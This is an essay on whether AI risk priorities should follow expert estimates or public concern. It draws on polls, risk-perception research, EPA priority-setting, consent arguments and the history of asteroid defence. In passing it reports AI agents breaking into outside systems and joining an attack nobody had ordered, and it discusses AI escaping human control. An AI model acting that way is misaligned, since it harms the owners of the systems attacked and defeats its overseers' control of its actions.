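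Advocacy groups write some of the poll questions themselves. Pollsters for Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI "could be used in ways that are dangerous", giving weapons of mass destruction and blackmail as examples. Of the respondents, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. Almost any specialist would say yes, even one who thinks such uses very unlikely, so the answers don't show how worried people are.

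### The public compared with experts

Pew's surveys asked more than 5,000 US adults and 1,000 AI experts the same questions, which makes the two groups easier to compare. According to the summary Wiblin published, 56% of the public but only 25% of the experts were highly concerned about AI causing job losses. Among experts, 51% would trust AI with important decisions, compared with 13% of the public.

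The experts also overestimated how often people interact with AI. Nearly 80% of them thought that people in the United States do so almost constantly or several times a day, but only 27% of adults said they did. Some of that gap may exist because people do not always know when they are using AI. Still, it matters for expert-led communication, because experts who overestimate their audience's experience of AI will find it hard to explain the risks well.

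The most detailed comparison of public and expert views comes from Germany. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, surveyed 1,100 members of the public and 119 academics who work on AI. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios, which ranged from AI creating many jobs to AI regarding humans as a threat. They rated how likely each scenario was within ten years, how risky and how useful it was, and how good or bad it was overall. Brauner and colleagues converted the ratings to a scale from −100 to +100, where zero is neutral.

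They then estimated how much each group's overall verdict depended on perceived risk and perceived benefit. A weight of 0.7 for benefit means that a 10-point rise in perceived benefit goes with a 7-point rise in the overall verdict, if perceived risk stays the same.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average perceived risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Average perceived benefit | −5.2 | 15.3 |
| Average overall verdict | −19.7 | −4.0 |
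| Weight of risk | −0.361 | −0.195 |
| Weight of benefit | 0.703 | 0.623 |

The public gives benefits about twice as much weight as risks, and the experts give them about three times as much. This difference does not by itself show that the two groups disagree about AI because they have different values, with the public more averse to risk.

But the weights explain little of the disagreement. Each group's formula for its overall verdict also includes a baseline, about −10 for the experts and −4 for the public. Applying the experts' formula to the public's risk and benefit ratings gives a verdict of −20, almost exactly the public's own. Applying the public's formula to the experts' ratings gives a verdict of about zero, slightly more positive than the experts' own. The public is more negative because it sees more risk and less benefit in AI.

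The gap between the public and experts comes mostly from beliefs about what AI does, so evidence could in principle narrow it. This favours the expert-led view of who should set priorities. If the gap came from values, information would not close it, and experts would have no special claim to be right. But people's beliefs about risk and benefit may depend on whether they like AI. Members of the public who thought AI riskier also tended to think it less useful, with a correlation of −0.64, compared with −0.30 among experts. Some people may have rated AI worse on both because they already disliked it.

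Experts also generally thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, especially that AI would improve health and favour certain groups of people. But the public gave much higher odds than experts to AI destroying humanity, escaping human control and making people lonely, which fits what Gruetzemacher and colleagues found among American voters. Even so, the two German groups agreed fairly well about which scenarios were more likely (a correlation of 0.73) and which were good or bad (0.86).

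The expert sample was weak. Brauner and colleagues found the academics, most of whom worked in Germany, through their own networks and publicly listed addresses. More than half described themselves as only well informed or as having basic knowledge. The results also predate the AI agents and break-ins that were in the news in 2026.

There is less evidence from other countries. Besides the British survey that the London team used for comparison, there is a survey of more than 10,000 people in eight countries by Kelley and colleagues (2021), which Brauner and colleagues cite. Worry was common in richer countries, while people in developing countries were more excited about AI. Campaigners for an international treaty might therefore find that people elsewhere do not share Americans' attitudes to AI, though the survey predates ChatGPT.

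### Worried, but voting on something else

The public is concerned about AI, but it is not a leading issue for voters. On 8 October 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) reported the share of registered voters who called each of 16 issues "very important" to their vote in the midterms. The economy came first with 84%. AI came eleventh with 44%, behind gun policy (45%) and ahead of the size of the federal government (43%).

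Even 44% overstates the priority voters give AI, because they could call as many issues very important as they liked. The 16 shares add up to 823%, so the average voter chose about eight issues. AI's share was below the average of 51%.

In November, the news agency AP surveyed roughly 100,000 midterm voters for its AP Voter Poll. About six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society than help it, but only about a quarter called AI a "crucial" factor in their vote, compared with about half for high prices.

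The share falls much further when people have to choose. When The Argument's poll asked voters to name their top two issues, just 6% included AI. In the same poll, 27% of voters thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, and 25% of all voters thought so but didn't name AI as a top issue. That leaves about 2% who both expected extinction and named AI, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected it. Among everyone else, about one in eighteen named AI. As far as these rounded figures can show, people who expected extinction were hardly any more likely than others to name AI as a top issue.

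If that is right, persuading more people that AI could kill everyone may do little to raise the salience of AI. It is also possible that many respondents do not really believe what they told the pollster, or that they believe it but think voting would not help.

Another explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for voters who see no effect in their own lives. Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's political data, made this argument with a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs. In most industries, voters opposed a ban on automation, but they did not oppose one in software engineering or manufacturing, the two already most exposed to AI. People also tend to think that AI is worse for others than for themselves. In the ABC poll, 57% called it bad for society and 49% bad for them personally. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found a similar pattern among 2,519 adults in October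 2025, of whom 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% thought so for the average American.

The parties have also given voters little to choose between. The ABC poll found that 26% trusted Democrats more on AI, 19% trusted Republicans more and 49% trusted neither. A voter who is anxious about AI but trusts neither party on it will reasonably vote on other issues. If so, politicians are partly responsible for AI's low salience, which could change if one of them made a credible offer.

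Pew found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby (43% a lot and 18% a little), and only 8% liked such leaders. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July, found that opposition to local data centres had risen 12 points in four months to 61%, while views of AI in general barely moved. A data centre is more tangible than AI in general, with an address, a water bill and a planning meeting that people can attend. Campaigners such as John Sherman hope to move people from opposing data centres to worrying about extinction from AI, but these polls do not show whether anybody makes that shift.

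### How firm are these opinions?

The heavy news coverage in September may not have frightened people. Some 69% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, and 39% thought AI's impact was negative, the highest share since the question was first asked in March. But the share was 36% in August, and each poll had a margin of error of about three points, so the rise may be due to chance.

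Other trends suggest that opinion of AI had worsened earlier. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that the share of Americans expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Quinnipiac found 53% in September, after Coxon's resignation. Over the same eleven months to March, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). These questions concern AI in general, so they don't show whether September's warnings changed minds about extinction.

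Opinion on regulation looks firmer, since it is similar across pollsters and question wordings. In Annenberg's summer survey, 68% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and in October two-thirds told Ipsos that it was not doing enough. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) describes a late-September AP-NORC poll in which 80% called it extremely or very important that the United States keep AI under human control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% backed independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

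People who already think AI development is too fast can easily accept a slower pace, though, and none of these questions included higher taxes or a lost job. Jerusalem Demsas, The Argument's editor, raised a similar problem with the magazine's finding that voters would support a universal basic income if AI caused mass unemployment. Supporters might have had $15,000 or $50,000 a year in mind, and few would have thought about what either would involve.

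Opinion can also move quickly once an event makes an issue concrete. Jain compares AI to abortion. Polls showed that overturning Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had guaranteed a right to abortion, would be unpopular, but they showed how badly it would hurt Republicans in 2022 only after it happened. Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis would make AI concrete in the same way. If so, AI's eleventh place in October 2026 would be a poor guide to how voters would rank it after a disaster.

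## Should priorities follow expert estimates or public concern?

Neither polls nor expert surveys give a settled order of AI risks, so someone has to decide which should count for more. American regulators faced the same problem with toxic waste, pesticides and nuclear power. Lawyers, psychologists and sociologists argued about it for decades, and most positions people now take on AI first appeared in that debate.

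### How fear distorts priorities

The argument for following expert estimates is that people judge how likely a danger is by how easily examples come to mind, and pay little attention to its probability if it is frightening enough. They also pick up fears from one another, so their mistakes add up instead of cancelling out. Because governments answer to voters, on this view, they spend money on frightening dangers while people die from others that get less attention.

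Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has done much to develop this case. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he calls the first step the availability heuristic and the second probability neglect, and adds other habits of mind, such as a belief that nature is benevolent, which makes man-made risks look worse. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (2010), Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that people who face a fearsome risk exaggerate the benefits of precautions. They might pay nearly as much to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a horrible death as a one-in-a-thousand chance.

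The third step comes from Kuran and Sunstein's *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). Someone who knows nothing about a chemical may reasonably take a neighbour's alarm as evidence of danger, and other people may then take that person's alarm as evidence too. Others have doubts but keep quiet, because doubt looks callous when children may be at risk. Both habits fill conversation and the news with examples of harm, which makes the danger seem even more likely. Kuran and Sunstein call this an availability cascade, and they call activists who set out to start one "availability entrepreneurs". They don't always mean the term as a criticism, since they think such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems.

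Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood of Niagara Falls in New York State. Between 1942 and 1953 the Hooker Chemical Company dumped more than 21,000 tons of waste in an abandoned canal there, covered it with dirt and sold the site to the school board for a dollar. The canal overflowed in 1976, after several wet years, and the local press began to report residents' fears. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) confirmed low levels of carcinogens in basements but did not consider them a threat. Lois Gibbs, who lived nearby, organised the residents, and her group later carried coffins to the state capitol to stay in the news. Anyone who questioned the danger risked being accused of helping to cover it up.

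In 1980 a study for the Justice Department found chromosomal abnormalities in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. Somebody leaked it before peer review, and the New York Times put it on the front page. Other scientists eventually discredited the study, but by then President Carter had ordered 700 more families to move and Congress had passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites. Congress had spent or committed $13.6 billion on those sites by 1994. Kuran and Sunstein wrote in 1999 that nobody had shown that Love Canal ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

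Kuran and Sunstein then compare this with less dramatic causes of death. Tobacco killed about 400,000 Americans a year, and poor diet and lack of exercise killed another 300,000. They think that tax incentives and information campaigns about diet and exercise could probably have saved tens of thousands of lives a year for much less than the cost of Superfund. They did not calculate this figure, so this fourth step rests on a plausible guess.

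Kuran and Sunstein chose cases to fit their theory, and they admit in a footnote that they exploit their readers' weakness for vivid examples. Some of the cases are also open to dispute. In 1989 an environmental group estimated that Alar, a chemical sprayed on apples, would give cancer to one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The EPA put the figure at one in 111,000 and later at one in 250,000, and a United Nations panel thought even that too high. Kuran and Sunstein side with the panel, but they cite two scientists who maintained that the science behind the scare was solid. Their article is good evidence that cascades happen, but it can't show how often the public overreacts.

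It is even harder to tell whether fear of AI is a cascade. At Love Canal, the EPA could take 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater and compare them with samples from elsewhere. The risk of human extinction can't be checked this way, because there is nothing to sample and no accident record. Polls taken before and after Jacob Coxon's resignation post show little clear change in attitudes to AI, though the post spread like a cascade and a sceptic may call it the start of one.

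The availability heuristic could also lead people to overestimate or underestimate the risk of human extinction. Extinction should seem unlikely because nobody remembers one, but many people remember *Terminator*. Experts are susceptible too. Kuran and Sunstein describe "local" cascades, confined to one town or one circle of activists, and the staff of a few AI companies seem prone to one because they hear one another's estimates of doom every day.

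Probability neglect is a serious charge against people who dread a negligible risk. Sunstein and Zeckhauser start from the claim that most catastrophic events have tiny probabilities, but experts disagree about whether that holds for AI, and a median estimate of 5% is not tiny. Sunstein also makes an exception for the worst cases. His *Paralyzing Principle* says it makes sense to spend money to prevent "a small chance of complete disaster", and his *Laws of Fear* proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for the most serious risks. Sunstein, a leading critic of public fear, would therefore accept large precautions against extinction even at fairly low odds, provided they did not create comparable dangers.

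### When the EPA ranked its own problems

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 EPA managers and experts tested the idea that spending follows public fear by comparing 31 environmental problems. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, ranked the problems separately by cancer risk, other health risks, harm to ecosystems, and harm to "welfare", such as damage to buildings or loss of visibility. It did not combine the four rankings or say which kind of harm mattered most.

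In EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), Frederick Allen, a member of the task force, compared its findings with opinion polls from 1984 to 1986 on 15 problems.

| Problem | EPA experts | Public's rank out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical waste disposal | Medium or low | 1 |
| Pesticides in food | High or medium | 7 |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health, low otherwise | 10 |
| Chemicals in consumer products | High for health, low otherwise | 11 |
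| Global warming | Low for health, high otherwise | 15 |

The EPA's effort followed the public's ranking of risks more closely than its own experts' ranking. Richard Morgenstern, who ran the EPA office behind the project, reported in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987) that the agency put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites and underground storage tanks, which its experts rated as medium or low risks, and little into indoor air pollution and global warming, which they rated as high risks. Congress had written the agency's goals into law, often in response to public fears, and the EPA had to carry them out, so the match with public opinion does not mean that officials shared those fears.

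Global warming is the strongest example in favor of following expert estimates. Allen thought the public ranked it last because its consequences lay in the future, its causes were diffuse and few people had heard much about it. Specialists recognized the danger before voters did. People who worry that AI could cause extinction see themselves in the same position, and extinction did come last in Ipsos's list of AI dangers. But Americans have now heard a great deal about extinction and can name the companies involved, so ignorance explains less of its low rank than it did for global warming in 1987.

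The public may also have been less confused about waste than its ranking suggests. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste disposal a most serious problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to threaten their own health, so people evidently knew the danger was local. They may have ranked waste first because they were outraged that a company could poison a town, even if it wasn't their own.

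Morgenstern acknowledged that the exercise produced "expert opinion rather than objective and quantitative analysis". The staff had hoped for hard data but mostly had to rely on judgement. For example, they had reasonably good figures on about 30 hazardous air pollutants but little or nothing on the hundreds or thousands of others, so they had to guess whether the 30 were the worst or merely the ones that someone had studied.

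The rankings also measured only the risk that remained after existing controls. Industrial water pollution ranked low partly because the agency had worked hard on it, so cutting that programme because of its ranking might bring the pollution back. The same mistake is possible with AI. If few people use chatbots to build biological weapons because companies train models to refuse and watch for attempts, a panel may rate the danger low, and a company may conclude that it can relax those safeguards.

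Another gap was that the staff ranked the problems by size without asking how much it would cost to reduce them. An independent panel of 39 scientists, engineers and managers reviewed the work and, in EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), advised aiming at "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction". That is a better rule than tackling the largest danger first. A huge risk that nobody knows how to reduce may deserve some research money and little else, while a medium one with an easy fix should take priority over it.

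Allen ended by asking whether a democratic government should spend where it can do the most tangible good or on the problems that upset people most, a question the rankings could not settle. Allen added that anxiety is a real harm to those who feel it. Kuran and Sunstein give this point less weight, writing that a programme to reduce an imaginary risk merely undoes psychological damage that the scare itself created.

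### What a death count leaves out

The EPA staff had deliberately ignored whether people chose a risk, whether they could control it and whether those who bore it also got the benefits. Psychologists had already found that these things matter a great deal to ordinary people.

Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, described studies in which different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies by riskiness. Members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power first, as did a group of college students, while experts ranked it twentieth. The experts' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year. Lay people could also estimate annual deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of riskiness did not follow those estimates because they were using the word "risk" to mean something broader.

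Paul Slovic and colleagues then asked people to rate hazards on many qualities and found that the ratings tended to fall into two groups. One, which Slovic called dread, combined lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair division of risks and benefits. The other was about the unknown, and combined being new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to do harm. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it.

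Suppose that mountaineering and a chemical plant each kill a hundred people a year. The climbers chose the risk and enjoyed the climb, while the plant's neighbours had no choice and got none of the profit. The death counts are equal, but someone could want the government to act on the plant first without being mistaken about the facts. Slovic concluded that lay people sometimes lack information, but that their idea of risk is richer than the experts' and reflects legitimate concerns that expert assessments typically omit.

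An AI that escapes human control would score near the top on both of Slovic's scales because it would be new, hard to understand, uncontrollable by definition and fatal to people who never agreed to the risk. Slovic's findings would therefore predict strong public alarm, which would not be foolish. A government can use that dread to judge how much a disaster would matter, but it needs other evidence to judge the likelihood, since people would dread the disaster just as much if the true chance were one in a billion.

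These qualities do not always give extinction risk priority over present harms, either. A schoolgirl whose classmates use AI to make fake sexual images of her has no more control over that risk than anyone has over superintelligence, and she gets no benefit from it. An adult who becomes dependent on a chatbot at least chose to start using it. A ranking that counted consent and fairness would move some present harms up and others down.

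Slovic's approach also helps explain the attention that small accidents get. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988), which Slovic co-wrote, examines why events that experts consider minor can cause strong public concern and large economic losses. Part of the answer is that people read an accident as a signal. They learn little new about trains from a crash that kills dozens, whereas a small leak from an unfamiliar kind of plant may reveal that its operators do not understand it. When OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, the damage mattered less than the evidence that agents would join an attack nobody had ordered, and a regulator who ranked incidents by damage would have missed that evidence.

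### Values or mistakes?

Sunstein could accept all this and still say that much public fear is error. Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues (2006) went further in *Fear of Democracy*, a review of *Laws of Fear*, arguing that disputes about risk are largely disputes about how people should live. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, summarises the debate in *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005). In his account, some economists treat people as "rational weighers", who balance risks and benefits sensibly, while Sunstein treats them as "irrational weighers", who try to do so and fail.

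Kahan and colleagues think that both models misdescribe how people judge risks. People who admire free enterprise tend to doubt environmental dangers, because accepting them would mean accepting limits on business, while people who distrust wealth and hierarchy tend to believe in the same dangers. Each group absorbs the evidence that suits its way of life, which Kahan and colleagues call cultural cognition. More facts may therefore not bring the two groups together, and *Cultural Cognition and Public Policy* (2006) calls it a mistake to assume that the public disagrees because it lacks scientific information.

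Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural cognition is a product of limited rationality. He argued that people in different groups fear different things partly because they copy those around them, as in a cascade but on a smaller scale. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that values shape experts' judgements too, and that officials with a real commitment to democracy must not dismiss popular views as mere failures of reasoning.

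Sunstein is right that a belief about whether a waste dump causes cancer is true or false, even if it also expresses a person's way of life. A family that moves because of a false belief still loses its home. But Kahan and Slovic are right that experts have values too, and in the London survey AI researchers' worries varied with where they worked.

How far Kahan's theory fits AI is not yet clear, because about half of Americans trust neither party on the subject and have not split into two camps. In their German survey, Brauner and colleagues traced the gap between the public and academics mostly to beliefs about AI, which seems to count against the theory. Kahan would reply that a clash of values normally looks to outsiders like a disagreement about facts, because people's values determine which facts they believe.

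Kahan and colleagues concede that the best defence of Sunstein's programme may be that expert cost-benefit analysis keeps these cultural quarrels out of the law. Experts who present AI safety as a technical matter may likewise calm a dispute that would otherwise divide people by party. That is a reason to give experts a leading role even if they have no better claim than anyone else to judge what matters.

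### The sheep farmers

In 1986, rain deposited radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl explosion on the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England, and the British government restricted the sale of sheep. Officials told farmers the restrictions would last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted many years. Scientists had assumed the soil would soon bind the caesium, as clay soils do, but the grass kept absorbing it from the acid, peaty soil of the hills, and the sheep ate the grass. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a mostly unsympathetic review in Times Higher Education of a book that covered the episode, accepted that the official advice was based on a false model of the soil.

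The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and argues in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that public acceptance of science depends on how far people trust the institutions behind it. The farmers had reasons for distrust. They lived near the Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor had caught fire in 1957, and many suspected that some of the contamination came from there. They also knew things about sheep that the scientists did not. When researchers fenced sheep into small plots to test whether a clay mineral would reduce contamination, farmers warned that hill sheep would lose condition in pens and spoil the results. The researchers later abandoned the experiment.

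The farmers had no degrees, but they corrected the experts about sheep and about overconfident forecasts, though they did not work out the chemistry of caesium. Harry Collins and Robert Evans re-examined the case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* and concluded that it is a mistake to think of the farmers as laypeople at all. They call the ability to add to a field's knowledge "contributory expertise", which people can gain through experience as well as training. They distinguish it from political rights, which everyone has. Their theory sometimes calls for more public involvement in technical decisions and sometimes for less.

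Many people whose work is affected by AI are in the farmers' position. Teachers know what happens to a class that stops writing its own essays, and call-centre workers know which customers the new system doesn't help. Their evidence should change how anyone ranks present harms, but the standard surveys of published AI researchers do not collect it. Nobody has this kind of knowledge about extinction. The nearest equivalent to the farmers is perhaps the engineer who reads the logs of AI agents every day, so there is a case for listening to staff who resign, within the limits of what they have seen.

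### The argument from consent

A surgeon knows the odds of an operation far better than the patient does, but the patient decides whether to have it. Under the argument from consent, the same rule holds for public risks. It is wrong to expose people to serious danger without their agreement, even if things turn out well. Companies that build superintelligence would expose eight billion people, none of whom can opt out, to a danger that some of the companies' own researchers put above 10%. Those people are therefore entitled to a say in whether it is built.

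Evidence of probability neglect does not refute this argument, which is about rights rather than forecasts. Regulators accepted a version of it long ago. William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the EPA whom Allen quotes, said that responsibility for decisions about risk "must be shared with the American people".

A society that required each person's consent to being put at risk would have no cars, power stations or aeroplanes. Every driver, for example, puts pedestrians at a small risk without asking them. People put up with driving because most of them gain from it and a legislature they elect can change the rules. Consent for AI would also have to be collective, but no legislature represents everyone who would die if AI caused human extinction.

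Delay also imposes risks. If advanced AI would cure a disease, some patients would die of it during a moratorium they never agreed to. Sunstein makes the general point that there are risks on all sides, so a rule against imposing any risk would forbid every option, including doing nothing. This is a good objection to giving each person a veto, but a much weaker one to letting the people affected weigh the dangers of AI and of delay themselves.

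Appeals to consent also settle less than their supporters may want. They can show that a government needs public permission before allowing something dangerous, but they give little guidance on how a foundation should divide its grants between research on bias and research on loss of control. And consent has to be informed. Few patients would agree to an operation if the surgeon put the chance of death somewhere between one in a thousand and one in five.

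### Following the experts in numbers

If expert estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI run from 0.1% to 20%, the expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive run from 8 million to 1.6 billion, a 200-fold range. Following expert estimates therefore does not settle how to rank priorities, because the ranking depends on which expert is followed.

Suppose that preventing extinction competes for funding mainly with preventing a pandemic engineered with AI's help. If the pandemic has a 10% chance of happening and would kill 100 million people, it causes 10 million expected deaths. Extinction would cause fewer expected deaths than the pandemic if its probability were 0.1%, more if it were above 0.125%, and 160 times as many if it were 20%.

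Ranking dangers by size is not enough to set priorities, as the EPA's reviewers pointed out. Suppose also that the same sum of money could either halve the chance of the pandemic, averting 5 million expected deaths, or fund safety research that cuts the chance of extinction by one part in a hundred.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected deaths averted by the research |
|---|---|---|
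| 0.1% | 8 million | 80,000 |
| 5% | 400 million | 4 million |
| 20% | 1.6 billion | 16 million |

An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 5% thinks it is 40 times as great a danger as the pandemic, but should still spend the money on the pandemic. An expert who says 10% should spend it on preventing extinction, because the better choice changes at 6.25%, well inside the range of respectable opinion. The effect of the research is also a guess, and probably a worse one than the chance of extinction, because there is no record of averted extinctions to learn from.

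Averaging the experts' estimates does not remove the problem, since someone has to choose which average to use. The AI Impacts survey's median of 5% gives 400 million expected deaths, and its mean of 16.2% gives 1.3 billion. In the example above, the money would go to the pandemic under the median and to reducing extinction risk under the mean.

Priorities also depend on how much weight to give people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Anyone who counts future generations in full will put extinction first even at a probability of 0.1%, while anyone who counts only the living may not. The EPA's working groups had to settle a milder form of this question, whether to give less weight to harms far in the future. Expertise in toxicology or machine learning can't answer it, because it concerns what people owe their descendants, and the public has as good a claim to decide that as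 anyone.

### Putting the two together

Kuran and Sunstein distrusted popular fear, but they did not want to leave policy to technical experts. They write that even if regulating bicycles would save more lives than regulating coal-fired power plants, the government should not necessarily start with bicycles, because voters may have good reasons to treat the two risks differently. They ask only that those reasons still hold once the facts are described accurately.

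A citizens' assembly is an attempt to meet that condition. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot so that the group resembles the population, and pay them for their time. The members question experts about the facts over several days. Organisers then ask them for a decision based on their own judgement of what matters.

For *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) ran two citizens' juries in the United Kingdom, each with 18 people and lasting five days. The jurors had to choose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. They considered two medical uses, diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients, and two non-medical uses, screening job applicants and choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme.

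In the medical cases the jurors preferred accuracy to explanations. In the other two they valued explanations at least as highly as accuracy, partly because explanations help people to spot bias and show a rejected applicant what to improve. Van der Veer and colleagues concluded that the public may care less about explanations in medicine than professionals often assume. If experts had set the priority on the public's behalf, they could have given patients a worse diagnosis in exchange for an explanation the patients did not much want. A simple poll would have been a poor substitute for the juries, since few people have a view on this trade-off before someone explains it to them.

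The juries had two advantages that a jury on AI priorities would lack. The organisers could stipulate how accurate each system was, but there is no agreed probability of extinction to give jurors. The 36 jurors were also choosing among a few options in familiar settings, which is a smaller task than weighing fake images against human extinction. A jury on AI priorities could still decide how much caution a range of estimates from 0.1% to 20% justifies, whether to count people not yet born, and how much worse a risk is when its victims had no choice. Experts could then apply those answers to their own estimates of likelihood and cost.

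Much would depend on how a citizens' jury is run. Kuran and Sunstein considered a similar method, the deliberative poll devised by the political scientist James Fishkin. Participants discuss a subject for several days and then answer a questionnaire in private. Kuran and Sunstein objected that the privacy comes too late, because people who misrepresent their opinions during the discussion mislead the other participants, and a cascade can develop within the assembly. They suggested adding anonymous polls before the end and showing participants the results, so that people with unspoken doubts learn that others share them.

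Choosing the right witnesses is harder. A jury would probably put extinction near the top if it heard only from Anthropic's safety researchers, and misuse if it heard only from the London team's typical respondent. Organisers would need witnesses from several of the expert groups, including some who think the chance of extinction is negligible, and would have to publish how they chose them.

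## Does ridicule affect which AI risks are taken seriously?

Combining expert estimates with public judgement works only if experts say what they think. For years, an expert who told officials that AI might kill everyone could expect some of them to smile. Many people who work on AI risk believe this embarrassment kept extinction lower on the list of priorities than the arguments warranted. But people also laugh at claims that deserve it, so campaigners can't treat mockery as a sign that they are right.

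### How a joke could change priorities

A researcher who expects ridicule may say nothing or mention a danger that sounds more respectable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote in its 2024 communications strategy that many people at more pragmatic organisations agree with it in private but give a "watered-down version" in public. Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint about AI company staff when he resigned from Anthropic. MIRI gave no names or numbers, and campaigners may overestimate private agreement because they want to believe in it.

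Other people may then mistake the silence for disagreement. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Nate Soares (2025) describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest remark anyone made was that future AI might help Iranians produce nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence wiping out humanity was a much bigger worry, and that it could start in as little as three years.

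Suppose a hundred researchers are all worried about extinction, and each would say so in public once ten others had. Nobody will go first, so they all stay silent. A journalist who hears no warnings concludes that the field is unconcerned, and each researcher concludes the same about the other 99. A private survey can reveal the worry, and a joint statement can let researchers express it publicly at the same time. That may be one reason so many scientists signed the extinction statement of 2023 at once. Kuran and Sunstein described the reverse at Love Canal, where the doubters kept quiet. Sceptics may likewise keep quiet inside an AI company whose staff talk constantly about doom.

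News pictures can add to the problem, because there are no photographs of an AI catastrophe and an editor may well use a picture of a killer robot instead. The argument about loss of control does not depend on robots, since an AI that could break into banks and power grids would be dangerous without a body. Readers who dismiss the idea of killer robots may think they have rejected that argument. In September 2026, Donald Trump similarly described the fear he was dismissing as "Robots will be marching into our Cities", according to RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026).

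Politicians have their own reason to avoid the subject, since an opponent can use a strange remark against them for years. Soares wrote in 2025 that members of Congress had praised his forthcoming book in private but that none would yet endorse it publicly. Some of that praise may have been politeness.

If ridicule affects which risks are taken seriously, money and attention shift towards dangers that people can mention without embarrassment, such as terrorism. For AI, though, the evidence comes mostly from people who want more alarm about it. The history of asteroid defence is better documented.

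### The giggle factor

An asteroid or comet more than a kilometre wide hits the Earth about once in 100,000 years. Averaged over time, large impacts kill hundreds of people a year, about as many as some ordinary natural hazards, although in almost every year the toll is zero. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998), by an astronomer who took part in the events, describes how slowly people responded to the risk. Don Yeomans, who ran NASA's programme on near-Earth objects, recalled in The Dish's *From Amnesia To Armageddon* (2013) that people would laugh and ask, "when was the last time?", a reaction astronomers called the giggle factor.

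In 1988 Clark Chapman and David Morrison submitted a paper on the present-day danger of asteroid impacts to a conference about mass extinctions. The organisers at first rejected it, partly because they feared it would distort a rational discussion of the dinosaurs, but later allowed a poster. Vice-President Dan Quayle raised the danger in a speech to aerospace engineers, and after columnists made fun of him he was reportedly angry with the aide responsible. When Congress asked NASA for plans, the agency sent brief, diluted reports in 1993, printed few copies and issued no press releases. NASA had reportedly set aside $1.5 million for searches, but less than $500,000 reached the astronomers.

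Chapman only partly blames the giggle factor. NASA's head of space science also saw asteroid searches as competing with basic research. NASA never released a 90-page report drafted by scientists at a 1981 workshop. Chapman interviewed those involved and concluded that the workshop's overcommitted chairman had never finished the report, though some people had suspected NASA of withholding it because the agency disliked its discussion of using nuclear weapons in space.

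In July 1994 the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 crashed into Jupiter and left black spots as large as the Earth, which people could see through small telescopes. After that the danger was hard to laugh off, but the search for asteroids still had to compete for funding, which came more slowly. In 1995 NASA advised against starting a ten-year search that would have cost about $60 million. By 2002 astronomers had found more than half of the large asteroids that come near the Earth, according to testimony to Congress published by SpaceRef (2002). Scientific American's *When the Sky Falls, Where Will NASA Be?* reports that NASA later told Congress it could not afford to find 90% of the smaller ones by 2020.

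Ending the ridicule would probably change less for AI than it did for asteroids. Astronomers could work out how often impacts happen by counting craters on the Moon and dating them with rocks from the Apollo missions. Nobody can do that for AI, and expert estimates of the risk of extinction differ 200-fold. The remedy for asteroids was also cheap. One committee proposed six telescopes for $50 million, plus $10 million a year to run them, and no industry stood to lose. Halting the most advanced AI would cost companies a fortune, and opponents argue that it might give China the lead. Politicians therefore have much better reasons than embarrassment to resist a halt.

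### When laughter is evidence

Laughter is evidence against a claim only if people laugh more readily at false claims than at true ones. Suppose a strange claim has a 10% chance of being true. If an audience laughs at 90% of false strange claims and 60% of true ones, its laughter lowers that chance to about 7%. If a panel of specialists laughs at 90% of the false ones but only 10% of the true ones, its laughter lowers the chance to about 1%. Laughter is therefore stronger evidence when the people laughing can tell true claims from false ones, which usually means they have looked at the argument.

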